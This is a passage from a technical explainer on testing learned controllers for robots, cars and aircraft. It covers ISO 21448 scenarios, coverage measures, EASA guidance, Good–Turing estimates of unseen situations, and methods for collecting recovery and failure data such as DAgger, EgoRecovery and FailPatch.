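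The grid gives every combination equal weight, however often it would occur on the road, and deliberately varies the controller's own switching settings, so the 16.9% does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on the road. With the best combination of settings, 54 of 96 trials passed. All 24 trials with the half-second wait failed, while 54 of the other 72 (75%) passed. Much of the fall from 90.11% therefore came from unsuitable settings, although unfamiliar starting states also caused failures with the best settings.

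The trials also show why it matters to define failure correctly. The simulator's built-in score counted the car's heading after the controller had handed back control. By that score, the best combination of settings had a 54.2% success rate, although the car did not complete the turn during the manoeuvre in any of those trials.

Hazard analysis and physical reasoning can both identify conditions missing from the log, but they depend on what the analysts think to ask. Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits sensing errors, actuator faults and other road users. Recorded data are most useful for checking such a list. If a recorded state falls outside the experts' limits, they missed something, while conditions within the limits that have no records are candidates for testing. Whichever method a team uses, it still has to estimate exposure separately.

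### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Even a good list will miss some dangerous situations. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For the warehouse robot, a dry, empty aisle is known and safe. A wet floor is unknown and hazardous until testers see the robot slide on it, after which it is known and hazardous. A new shelf colour that nobody considered is unknown and safe if it does not affect the robot. The overall aim, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

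For known hazardous scenarios, ISO asks developers to identify the weakness in the system and the triggering condition that exposes it. The robot's weakness is late braking, and the triggering condition is a wet floor. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes tests that combine a triggering condition, such as a wet floor, with an operational situation, such as a person crossing at the end of the aisle. Developers test the sensing, the planning and the complete system. If the risk is too high, they modify the system or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis.

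Because nobody can write a specific test for an unknown hazardous scenario, ISO requires evidence that the total remaining risk from such scenarios meets a criterion set beforehand. It recommends exploratory real-world testing and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues explain the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason, which must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between unneeded braking events must be at least M/A. Developers take the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the requirement stricter. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten the road tests needed to meet such a target and found none that could fully replace them.

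ISO 21448 has no separate evaluation clause for the two safe groups, but developers still need evidence before they move a scenario into the known and safe group. After repairing the robot's braking, for example, they would have to test the robot on wet floors again.

Developers also have to look for hazards outside the ODD. One of ISO's examples of misuse is a driver switching on an automated system outside the conditions given in the user manual. If developers can reasonably foresee this, they must consider it as a possible triggering condition. A maker who writes "dry floors only" in the robot's manual would still have to consider what happens on a wet floor.

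### How the description goes wrong

An unlisted parameter can vary unintentionally. In the J-turn trials, the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the fog runs began, unlike in the runs in other weather. Chandra Shekar and colleagues noticed this in their logs, but they cannot tell whether the fog setting or the rolling start caused the low pass rate. Monitoring during operation cannot make up for a missing parameter. Christensen and colleagues suggest using affinity to warn operators when a system drifts from familiar conditions, but if the robot does not measure floor moisture, a wet aisle gets the same affinity as a dry one.

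Exposure can be badly wrong even when the parameter is on the list. Suppose that the warehouse roof leaks only during three rainy months. The floor is still wet on 1 run in 2,000 over the year, but that now means 1 run in 500 during the rainy months and none in the other nine. The fleet of 100 robots makes 600,000 runs in a dry month, and its log gives wet floors an exposure of zero. Treating those runs as independent, an analyst would calculate a 95% upper bound of

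3/600,000 = 1/200,000,

which is a hundred times lower than the true yearly figure. A larger fleet would make the bound lower still, and more misleading. When the rain comes, the robots will make 40 wet runs a day and fail on about eight of them.

The analyst needs records from more seasons. Weather records and a few years of maintenance logs would reveal the problem sooner than another million runs from the same dry season. A car company makes the same mistake if it collects all its data in a city without snow and then uses those exposure figures for a city with snowy winters.

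Conditions can also change after release. The roof may deteriorate, or the robots may meet people more often because the operator has hired more staff. ISO 21448 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, which includes checking the risk estimate made at release. The warehouse operator could count wet runs each day during the rainy months and compare the count with the expected 40. If the count rose to 120, the operator would need a new risk estimate, even if the software had not changed. This comparison works only for conditions that somebody records, so the operator should also investigate any failure that the listed conditions do not explain.

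## Measuring how much of those conditions the data cover

Once engineers have a list of conditions, they can label each recorded run with the conditions it contains and look for gaps. They can then use these labels to calculate coverage in several ways.

### Counting cells

The simplest measure divides each parameter into levels and treats every combination of levels as a cell:

cell coverage = cells that contain at least one run / all cells.

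Suppose the engineers describe the warehouse with six parameters and divide each into five levels. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of levels, or cells. Even if they picked a cell at random for each run, 20,000 runs would leave about 28% of the cells empty. Routine operation leaves far more empty, because most runs fall into a few common cells. A seventh parameter with five levels would raise the number of cells to 78,125.

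Some cells are empty because their conditions cannot occur together. For example, a robot that stops whenever its scanner fails will never travel at full speed with a failed scanner. Engineers need to remove such cells from the total, or coverage can never reach 100%.

The figure also depends on where the levels begin and end. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define light rain as 0 to 0.25 cm per hour, the mildest fog as any visibility above 1,610 metres, and light snow as any visibility above 1 km. These levels are reasonable for stating an operational design domain (ODD), but a coverage measure also needs a separate level for "none". Without one, data from clear, dry days would count as covering light rain, mild fog and light snow.

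### Counting combinations

A less demanding requirement is that the data contain every combination of levels for any two parameters, or any three, whatever the values of the others. This suits failures that depend on only a few conditions at once.

With six parameters, there are 15 ways to choose two of them. Each choice has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 375 pairs. There are 20 ways to choose three parameters, with 125 combinations each, which makes 2,500 triples.

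Each run covers 15 pairs and 20 triples, so testers who can set the conditions can cover all 375 pairs in as few as 25 runs. They number the levels of each parameter from 0 to 4 and use every combination of levels a and b for the first two parameters once. They set the other four parameters to the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. A similar arrangement covers all 2,500 triples in 125 runs.

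Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a measure called k-projection coverage, where k is the number of parameters considered together. Experts give each level a weight according to its importance. Multiplying the weights of the levels in a combination gives w, the number of data points the combination needs. If the data contain n such points, coverage is

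Σ min(n, w) / Σ w,

where the sums run over all combinations of levels for every choice of k parameters. Taking the minimum prevents extra data on a common combination from making up for missing data on a rare one. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the share of combinations that appear at least once.

Coverage depends heavily on k, the number of parameters considered together. Cheng and colleagues give an example with six data points and three parameters, each with three levels of weight 2. Three points are in one cell, two in another and one in a third, and the three cells differ in every parameter. Coverage is 83% for single levels (15 of the 18 points required) but only 17% for pairs (18 of 108). For triples, which are whole cells in this example, the formula gives less than 3% (6 of 216).

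Counting combinations saves more work as the list of parameters grows. Twenty parameters with three levels each make almost 3.5 billion cells, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the triples, apparently because they multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

New data are most useful when they fill several gaps at once. In an example from *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), the data contain six of the 21 pairs of conditions. Adding one image of a muddy, curved road under a cloudy sky raises coverage to 9/21. Finding the smallest set of additions can be computationally very hard, so Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program to propose scenarios that increase coverage as much as possible. Their prototype then creates matching images with a traffic simulator and image-synthesis software.

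Pair coverage can miss a failure that requires three conditions. Suppose the robot overruns its stopping line only when the floor is wet, the load is heavy and the scanner is dirty. The 25-run test contains 500 of the 2,500 triples, so it has about one chance in five of including this one. The 125-run test would include it. But even triple coverage does not require a test that combines five conditions, such as high beam, fog, rain, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

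### What EASA asks for in aviation

The EASA concept paper on machine learning describes coverage under "anticipated" means of compliance, the kinds of evidence the agency expects to accept. To check whether a data set is complete, an applicant can use a cell count, dividing the ODD into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. EASA says the size of the boxes should reflect the precision each parameter needs, but it sets no minimum number of points. It expects the assessment to vary from case to case and usually to require extensive expert judgement.

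EASA says the test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Applicants should evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and repeat this once the model is running on its target hardware. They should also check throughout the ODD that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the model's output.

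The phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" is ambiguous. Six parameters form only 15 pairs, and an applicant could claim to have covered a pair after trying a few values of each parameter. Covering all 375 pairs of levels is a much stronger requirement. The applicant and the assessor should therefore agree on the levels before anyone looks at the results.

The wording may also change. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026) and allowed ten weeks for comments. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. Requirements outside aviation can be even vaguer. For example, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy does not specify how to measure the coverage it requires of training data.

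### The German Aerospace Center's method

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, interpret EASA's completeness requirement strictly. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), want at least one test in every relevant cell, which goes well beyond covering pairs. To make this feasible, they reduce the number of cells first:

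1. Engineers group parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, they can merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter if this does not hide differences that matter for safety.
2. They work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependences follow from physics, while engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. They exclude cells that cannot occur or cannot lead to harm. They may exclude cells that are merely improbable only if the certification authority agrees.
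4. They divide each parameter into levels, using narrower levels where risk is high.
5. They list the cells that contain no test and turn them into new tests until none are left.

The researchers applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that warns pilots of collisions and advises them to climb or descend. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude of the other aircraft (100 levels), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 levels each), the time until their closest approach (60 levels) and the system's previous advice (nine values). Their combinations make 55,296,000 cells.

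With so few variables, the researchers skipped the grouping step. They used one level for the previous advice and one for the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft never climbed or descended in their scenarios. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

They then applied two physical constraints. A conflict requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically, so there must be enough time to close the gap between them. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest height difference that can still lead to a conflict is therefore

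h = 100 + 53.3τ feet.

The first constraint allowed distances of up to 633 feet with ten seconds left, and the full 1,500 feet of the ODD from about 26 seconds. The second excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints reduced the 192,000 cells by 60%, to 76,416.

The researchers had 1.97 million records from earlier work, but these occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the constraints, 76,416 cells were still considered relevant, and the records occupied 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Each occupied cell held about 300 records on average, so the large number of records did not mean that many cells were covered. The earlier scenarios were not designed to cover the cells, and the useful result is a list of the 74,415 relevant cells that still need a test.

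The second constraint appears to exclude some dangerous combinations, although Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction preserves every combination relevant to safety. Suppose the other aircraft is 20 feet above and five seconds from its closest approach, while the pilot's own aircraft descends at 200 feet per minute. The vertical gap is growing, but it will be only about 37 feet when they pass, well within the 100-foot limit. Merging the nine previous advisories is also questionable. The system takes its previous advisory into account to keep its advice consistent, so it may respond differently to the same encounter depending on what that advisory was. Reviewers should look for such counterexamples, because an excluded cell never appears on the list of gaps.

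The trial did not use narrower levels where risk is high, but the researchers suggest dividing time to closest approach more finely in the range where pilots can still react, since advice is most valuable there.

Some measures do not use levels. One method draws a sphere around each data point and calculates how much of the ODD the spheres fill. According to Stefani and colleagues, the result depends strongly on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%.

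### Estimating what is missing from the data

The measures above compare the data with a list of conditions. It is also possible to estimate how often the system will meet a type of situation that has not yet appeared in the data, even if nobody thought to list it. Unseen mass is the probability that the next situation is of such a type. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

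unseen mass ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of runs and N₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. Suppose that an analyst sorts the 20,000 warehouse runs into types and finds 60 that occurred exactly once. The estimate is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. The fleet makes that many runs each day, so the operator should expect about 60 runs a day to involve a type absent from the log.

This works because a run whose type occurs nowhere else in the log would have been of a new type if it had come last. The log has 60 such runs out of 20,000, so the chance that the next run is of a new type is about 0.3%.

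The algebra gives the same answer. If type i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from n runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of types that occur exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost exactly n times the expected unseen mass when the unseen types are rare.

The estimate shows how much of the system's future operation will involve types of situation that are missing from the log. Suppose the warehouse operator wants no more than one failure in 10,000 runs. If the robot failed on every unseen type, those types alone would cause 30 failures in 10,000 runs. The robot will probably handle many of them, but the operator cannot tell which from the log. The operator needs more data, or evidence that the robot handles unfamiliar situations safely, for example by stopping.

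#### What the estimate assumes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the runs are independent and come from the operating distribution. A log from the dry season therefore cannot be used to estimate how many new types will appear in the rainy season. Clustering also makes the estimate too low, because if ten runs cross the same puddle, it counts as a type seen ten times instead of once.

One remedy is to count the types that appeared in only one shift. If there are 90 such types in 200 shifts, the operator should expect about 90/200 = 0.45 new types in the next shift, or roughly one every two shifts.

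The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts situations into types. If "wet" and "dry" are the only types and both occur many times, N₁ is zero and so is the estimate. If the analyst records the exact position of every bin, every run may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. The analyst should therefore fix the sorting rule before counting, and choose types that could require the controller to behave differently.

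Even then, the analyst may overlook an important difference. If a labeller records a road worker holding a stop sign as "pedestrian beside stop sign", the situation counts as familiar, although the car needs to behave differently.

### Why unseen mass can fall slowly

Two logs with the same Good–Turing estimate can require very different amounts of further data. Suppose that the first warehouse has 163 rare types of situation, each occurring once in 20,000 runs on average. The second has 6,060 rare types, each occurring once in 2 million runs. After 20,000 runs, both would have about 60 types seen exactly once, and an unseen mass of 0.3%. The two figures then diverge:

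| Runs in the log | Unseen mass, first warehouse | Unseen mass, second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.29% |
| 200,000 | 0.00004% | 0.27% |
| 2,000,000 | practically zero | 0.11% |

The second warehouse has a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of rare types together make up a substantial share of the probability. Further runs there keep finding new types, but each one reduces the unseen probability only slightly. The number of types seen exactly twice helps distinguish the two warehouses early. After 20,000 runs, the first should have about 30 such types and the second probably none.

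A heavy tail also limits how much engineers can reduce the failure rate by waiting for failures and fixing them. Suppose the robot fails on each rare type until engineers have seen it fail on that type once and fixed the problem. After 20,000 runs in the first warehouse, they have fixed about 103 of the 163 types, and the failure rate has fallen from 0.82% to 0.30%. In the second, they have fixed about 60 of the 6,060 types, and the rate has fallen only from 0.303% to 0.300%.

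Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) applies this argument to self-driving cars. If real-world surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, just driving the cars and fixing failures as they appear may never make them safe enough. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, likewise say the long-tail challenge involves "seemingly endless" low-probability situations.

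The argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which developers have to find out for each place. A closed warehouse may have few rare types, while a city has many more. Koopman points out that the world also keeps changing. He thinks developers need to catch only enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he doubts that self-driving cars will manage this without human help in the foreseeable future.

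The argument is weaker if one repair fixes many types at once. Training the robot on a few puddles might teach it to handle hundreds of others. Koopman accepts in a 2018 post that developers can make progress by inferring whole classes of unusual situations from the ones they have observed. Developers can check whether a repair works more broadly by testing it on related situations that they did not use to make it.

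### Coverage by count, probability and risk

Formulas make the difference between these three kinds of coverage exact. Let sᵢ be 1 if the data contain condition i and 0 if they do not. With K conditions, the three versions are:

- by count: Σ sᵢ / K;
- by probability: Σ pᵢsᵢ;
- by risk: Σ pᵢfᵢcᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢfᵢcᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of the condition, fᵢ is the failure rate in it, and cᵢ is the harm a failure would cause. The Good–Turing method estimates coverage by probability without requiring a separate exposure for each condition. If the conditions absent from the data have a total probability of 0.3%, the data cover about 99.7% of future runs.

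Coverage by probability can be high even when the data have a serious gap. A warehouse log with no wet floors still covers 99.95% of runs. If the log includes wet floors, but only in empty aisles, it contains three of the four combinations of floor (wet or dry) and aisle (empty or occupied), so coverage by count is 75%. The missing combination, a person on a wet floor, occurs on 1 run in 4,000, so coverage by probability is 99.975%.

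If hitting a person counts as 100 times worse than hitting a shelf, the log covers about 1% of the risk, given the robot's usual failure rates on wet and dry floors.

Calculating coverage by risk requires failure rates, which nobody knows before testing. An analyst who assumed the same failure rate in all four conditions would calculate that the log covers 99.6% of the risk, because people are in the aisle far more often when the floor is dry. A supplier who reports coverage by risk should therefore state where the failure rates came from. Until there are test results, it is more useful to list each condition that has no data and in which a failure could injure someone.

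### Whether a good model can handle empty cells

A developer might object that a good model does not need an example from every cell. Learned controllers are useful because they can generalise, or respond correctly to inputs that were not in their training data. A robot trained on dry and wet floors may brake correctly on a damp one.

This is a reasonable objection to demanding that the training data cover every condition, but testers still need test data to find out whether the controller generalises to the empty cell. They can leave damp floors out of the training data and then test the robot on them. As on wet floors, 299 independent runs without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate to 1%, whatever the training data contained. The result would be much weaker evidence about ice, which lies outside the range of the training data.

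EASA also treats checking that the data are complete and representative as a prerequisite for ensuring performance on unseen data. An applicant therefore cannot skip the check on the grounds that the model can generalise.

Full coverage does not prove competence either. The J-turn trials covered all 1,152 cells of their grid, and the car failed in 83% of them. Stefani and colleagues warn that testing a cell shows only that testers tried those conditions, not that the system behaved correctly. They add that a neural network may internally represent two different situations in nearly the same way, or two similar ones very differently. Covering the listed parameters evenly does not rule this out.

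Assessors therefore need results for each condition, with enough runs to support a conclusion. Testing each of the 15,625 cells 299 times would require about 4.7 million runs, which would take the whole fleet 234 days. If testers can set the conditions, they can test each of the 375 pairs 299 times with 7,475 runs, which would take the fleet less than half a day.

The bound for a pair applies to the average failure rate over the combinations in which testers tried it, so they should vary the other parameters between repetitions. If they repeat the same 25 runs 299 times, they will never try 2,000 of the 2,500 triples, and the combination of wet floor, heavy load and dirty scanner may be one of those.

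## Collecting training data for rare states and recoveries

Developers can fill an empty cell in their list of conditions by recording runs under those conditions. They also need data from states that the controller reaches only through its own mistakes, which it can make even under the most familiar conditions. For example, the warehouse robot may drift towards a shelf on a dry floor, and a skilled operator's successful trips don't include examples of steering back to the middle of the aisle.

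### How small errors accumulate

Suppose that the robot makes 100 steering decisions per trip. In the states that the operator's demonstrations contain, it chooses wrongly once in 1,000 decisions, which would mean 0.1 mistakes per trip. In the worst case, though, the first mistake takes the robot into unfamiliar states, and every later decision on that trip is wrong as well. A mistake on the first decision then leads to 100 wrong decisions, a mistake on the second to 99, and so on. The expected number per trip is about

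0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5,

or 50 times the original estimate. Doubling the length of the trip would nearly quadruple this number, because the robot would have twice as many chances to make its first mistake and twice as far to go afterwards.

Ross and colleagues give a general limit. Let T be the number of decisions in a run and ε the error rate in the states that the expert visits. If the penalty for each decision is at most 1, imitation adds at most T²ε to the expert's total penalty. For the robot, this is 100² × 0.001 = 10. In some tasks the added penalty does grow with the square of T, so a tighter limit requires further assumptions. A robot that tends to drift back to the middle of the aisle by itself will do much better than the worst case.

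The limit grows only in proportion to T if the error rate ε holds in the states that the controller itself reaches and mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the operator can always bring the robot back within three decisions, u is 3 and the limit is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 instead of 10.

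Some mistakes cannot be undone. If the robot knocks a glass jar off a shelf, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again quadratic in T. Recovery data don't help in such cases, so the controller has to learn to avoid the mistake.

To get a low error rate in the controller's own states, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Developers train a controller on the expert's demonstrations.
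2. They let the controller run and record the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. Developers add the labelled states to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

The linear guarantee applies to the best controller in the series, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also depends on how well a single controller can imitate the expert across all the states collected, so more labels will not help if the model is too simple to learn both ordinary driving and recovery.

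Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on controllers for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no physical damage. DAgger collects data by running the partly trained controller, so a real robot could make mistakes near shelves and people.

### Where recovery data can come from

In a safer variant, a person supervises the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The recording then shows a correction from a state that the controller itself reached. But somebody has to watch every run, and a careful supervisor takes over before the robot gets into the worst states, so the data still lacks them.

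Developers can also stage failures, for example by placing the robot at an angle against the shelf and having an operator drive it out by remote control. They can repeat this as often as they like, but they can stage only failures that somebody has thought of. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) argue that handwritten lists of failure types, such as slips and incomplete grasps, require expertise and may miss much of the variety of real failures.

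A third option is to disturb good demonstrations. DART, a 2017 method, injects noise during demonstrations so that the controller learns to handle states slightly off the demonstrated path. In the warehouse, software could nudge the steering by two degrees while the operator drives and record the operator's correction. This takes little extra work, but it produces only states close to the demonstrations. Software can generate larger disturbances and corrections in a simulator, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. The J-turn simulator produced impossible tyre forces, so it would have been a poor source of examples on slippery roads.

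All these methods depend on identifying when a run went wrong, which can be difficult. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early error in a long task can stay hidden until a later step exposes it. For example, a robot might grip a bin off-centre and drop it two aisles later. If developers record only what to do after the drop, the robot learns to pick up dropped bins but not to correct its grip.

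### Recoveries demonstrated by people

Operating a robot by remote control is slow, so *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people demonstrating recoveries with their own hands while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. The four tasks were inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish off a table, fitting a disk into a groove and stacking two cubes. In each recording, the person starts from a staged failure, such as a disk lying crookedly beside its groove, and corrects it.

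An operator recorded an average of 516.5 usable recoveries per hour by hand, 10.5 times the 49.0 recorded by remotely controlling the robot. Both rates include time spent on setup, resets and discarded attempts. Most of the gain comes from using hands, since people also recorded ordinary successes about eight times faster that way. The clips of human recoveries are also short because they contain only the correction.

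A robot cannot copy these movements directly, because a gripper moves and touches objects differently from a hand. EgoRecovery reduces each moment of a human correction to four numbers that describe how much movement remains over the next short stretch, but not its direction. The robot learns the direction and how to handle contact from its own recoveries. A separate part of the controller, the gate, estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and leaves its normal behaviour largely unchanged if it does not.

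Ge and colleagues tested each version in 80 runs from normal starting positions and 80 from failed ones, with 20 of each per task. Every version had 50 successful robot demonstrations per task:

| Additional training data per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
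| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Successful demonstrations alone never enabled the robot to recover, even when people supplied 300 more of them. When the robot started from a failed state, adding fifty robot recoveries raised its success rate to 52.5%. The recoveries also helped when it started normally, presumably because it makes mistakes there too, but they doubled the number of robot demonstrations, which may explain some of that improvement.

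The case for human recoveries is less clear. Once the robot had recoveries of its own, adding 300 ordinary human successes raised its recovery rate to 65.0%. Replacing those successes with human recoveries raised the rate only to 71.2%, or five more runs in 80. The larger gain, 11 runs in 80, came from how EgoRecovery used the recordings. Leaving the recovery information on all the time cut the success rate for normal starts from 80% to 70%.

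For planning, it is more useful to compare datasets that take the same amount of operator time. At the measured speeds, an operator can collect either 80 robot recoveries or a mix of 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones in about 1.6 hours. The robot-only set gave a recovery rate of 60%, and the mixed set, with EgoRecovery, gave 85%. Replacing more of the robot data, to leave 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones, lowered the rate to 75%.

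The test failures were new arrangements of the kinds of failure seen in training. A robot that can realign a disk may not be able to deal with a disk stuck to its gripper. Ge and colleagues limit their findings to related failures in tabletop tasks.

### Learning from the robot's own failures

Two other recent methods start with failures that the robot produces itself, so nobody has to invent them. Both improve vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and both use an existing model, π0.5.

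#### Steering away from failed movements

In adaptive failure-informed learning, Zheng and colleagues run the model in simulation and collect its failures. They use a motion planner, which calculates a workable path, to correct some of the failed runs, and add the corrected runs to the successful examples. They use the uncorrected failures to train a second component that generates the kinds of movement that led to failure.

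The model produces a movement by starting with random noise and refining it in steps. At each step, the software subtracts λ times the failure component's proposal from the normal proposal, where

λ = α(1 − cos θ),

θ is the angle between the two proposals and α sets the overall strength. Successful and failed runs often begin with the same reach towards an object. The proposals then point the same way, λ is close to zero and the robot reaches normally. As they diverge, the correction becomes stronger.

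The researchers trained the full system on 1,500 successful, 1,000 corrected and 1,500 failed runs, then tested it on five simulated tasks with 150 runs each. The average success rate was 56% for the model trained only on successes and 70% with the corrected runs added. It rose to 74% when the software also steered away from failures with a fixed strength, and to 80% when the strength adapted. The corrected runs account for more than half of the total gain, though some of their contribution may come from having more data. They also accounted for most of the gain in three harder tasks with unfamiliar objects or clutter, where success rates rose from 11–16% to 41–55% with corrections, and to 48–64% with adaptive steering as well.

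The real-robot test involved one task, picking up a yellow cube, from five starting positions. The robot succeeded in 25 of 50 trials with steering off and 46 of 50 with it on. The improvement is large, but it is based on only ten trials from each position. In two positions the robot succeeded every time, but its true failure rate there could still be as high as one in four, as with the ten wet runs in the warehouse. Both versions had trained on the corrected runs, so the test measures only the effect of steering.

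#### Repairing a controller without corrections

*FailPatch* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) uses failures that nobody has corrected. The existing controller runs until it has produced 50 successes and 50 failures per task. GPT-5.5, a commercial AI model, then uses the camera images from each failed run to mark where the first visible mistake begins. In a check of 200 failed runs, its estimate was within one 50-action block of a human's 80% of the time.

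The controller stays frozen, but a small added component can change the internal values it uses to calculate its next movements. For each block of actions, the component either leaves these values alone or applies one of eight learned changes. Successful demonstrations show which changes lead to sensible movements. Failed runs show when the controller needs a change, and training then pushes the controller's internal values towards those recorded in similar successful states.

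In four simulated tasks with 100 runs each, FailPatch raised the average success rate from 49.5% to 60.5%. When its added component was trained only on demonstrations, the rate was 49.25%, so the component alone did not produce the gain. Retraining the whole model on demonstrations gave 52.75%. When Yu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures and clutter, FailPatch raised the average from 28.0% to 37.5%.

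Locating the mistake was essential. When the researchers tried the simpler method of retraining the controller with every action in a failed run labelled as a failure, its success rate fell to 40.75%. Much of a failed run may consist of good movements, which this labelling teaches the controller to treat as bad. But GPT-5.5 receives only images, so it can miss a mistake that is hidden from the camera or shows up only as excessive force.

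The number of failures also mattered:

| Failed runs per task | Average success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.25% |
| 10 | 53.0% |
| 30 | 58.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% |

The last 20 failures added only two percentage points. The first few runs probably reveal the most common kinds of failure, while later ones often repeat them.

Yu and colleagues tested each method on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each of three tasks. The original controller succeeded in 37 of its 90 trials and FailPatch in 52. The best competing method, a form of light retraining on demonstrations, succeeded in 41. FailPatch's lead of 11 successes over that method could plausibly be chance. The methods were tested in separate blocks instead of being alternated, so a change in the lighting or the condition of the grippers could have favoured one of them.

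#### Why this is harder when failures are rare

These controllers fail often, which makes their failures easy to collect. At a success rate of 49.5%, about 100 runs produce 50 failures. The warehouse robot fails once in 10,000 runs, so collecting 50 failures would take about 500,000 runs, or 25 days for the fleet of 100. If the developers wet the floor, the robot fails on one run in five, so a single robot produces 50 failures in 250 runs, which takes a little over a day. The developers also need to keep some failures out of training to test the repair.

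### Whether routine deployment supplies rare cases

Developers can stage only conditions that someone has already identified, so they still need a source of unexpected ones. Whether ordinary operation provides enough of them is disputed.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expects very large volumes of driving to cover rare situations. In January 2026, replying to a post about Tesla's lead in data over its competitors, he wrote that safe driving without supervision needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reports his reason, which was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity".

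Arithmetic gives this view some support. A situation that arises once in 50 million miles would occur about 200 times in 10 billion miles, compared with about five times in Waymo's 270 million. Supervised driving also produces the type of data DAgger needs, because each time a driver takes over, the car can record a correction from a state that its own controller reached. But a long tail does not by itself justify the figure of 10 billion. If the tail is heavy enough, many types of situation will still not have occurred after that many miles.

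Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles later in 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), the cars were adding about 29 million miles a day by late April, twice as many as at the start of the year. Carscoops reported that 3.7 billion of the miles were in cities and that Tesla had still not delivered an unsupervised version. The milestone provides no evidence that volume alone is sufficient, but it does not refute Musk, who called the data necessary without promising that they would be enough. The total counts miles driven with the system on under a driver's supervision, and Tesla may have trained on far fewer.

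The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most robots collect little useful training data during deployment. Customers usually need a robot that succeeds at least 97% of the time, and the easiest way to achieve this is to restrict the task. A robot that inserts the same plug at the same workstation all day encounters few new situations. When it fails, the recording provides only one example of the failure, and developers often need many variations to correct it.

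The essay's main example is a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which cut failures from 98 to 20 per 1,000 attempts. The robot then had to work about five times as long to produce the same number of failures. This supports the claim that failures become scarcer as a controller improves, but it is a single case. The essay gives no count of the useful failures that deployed robots produce.

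The two positions are closer than they appear. Musk was writing about cars on public roads, and the essay treats self-driving as an exception because the task is valuable enough that collecting endless data on it can be worthwhile. It makes a similar exception for homes, where conditions vary widely and companies such as 1X can have a person take over remotely when a robot gets stuck. According to the essay, even large fleets of other robots should eventually produce enough useful data, provided that they do varied work and their owners share the recordings.

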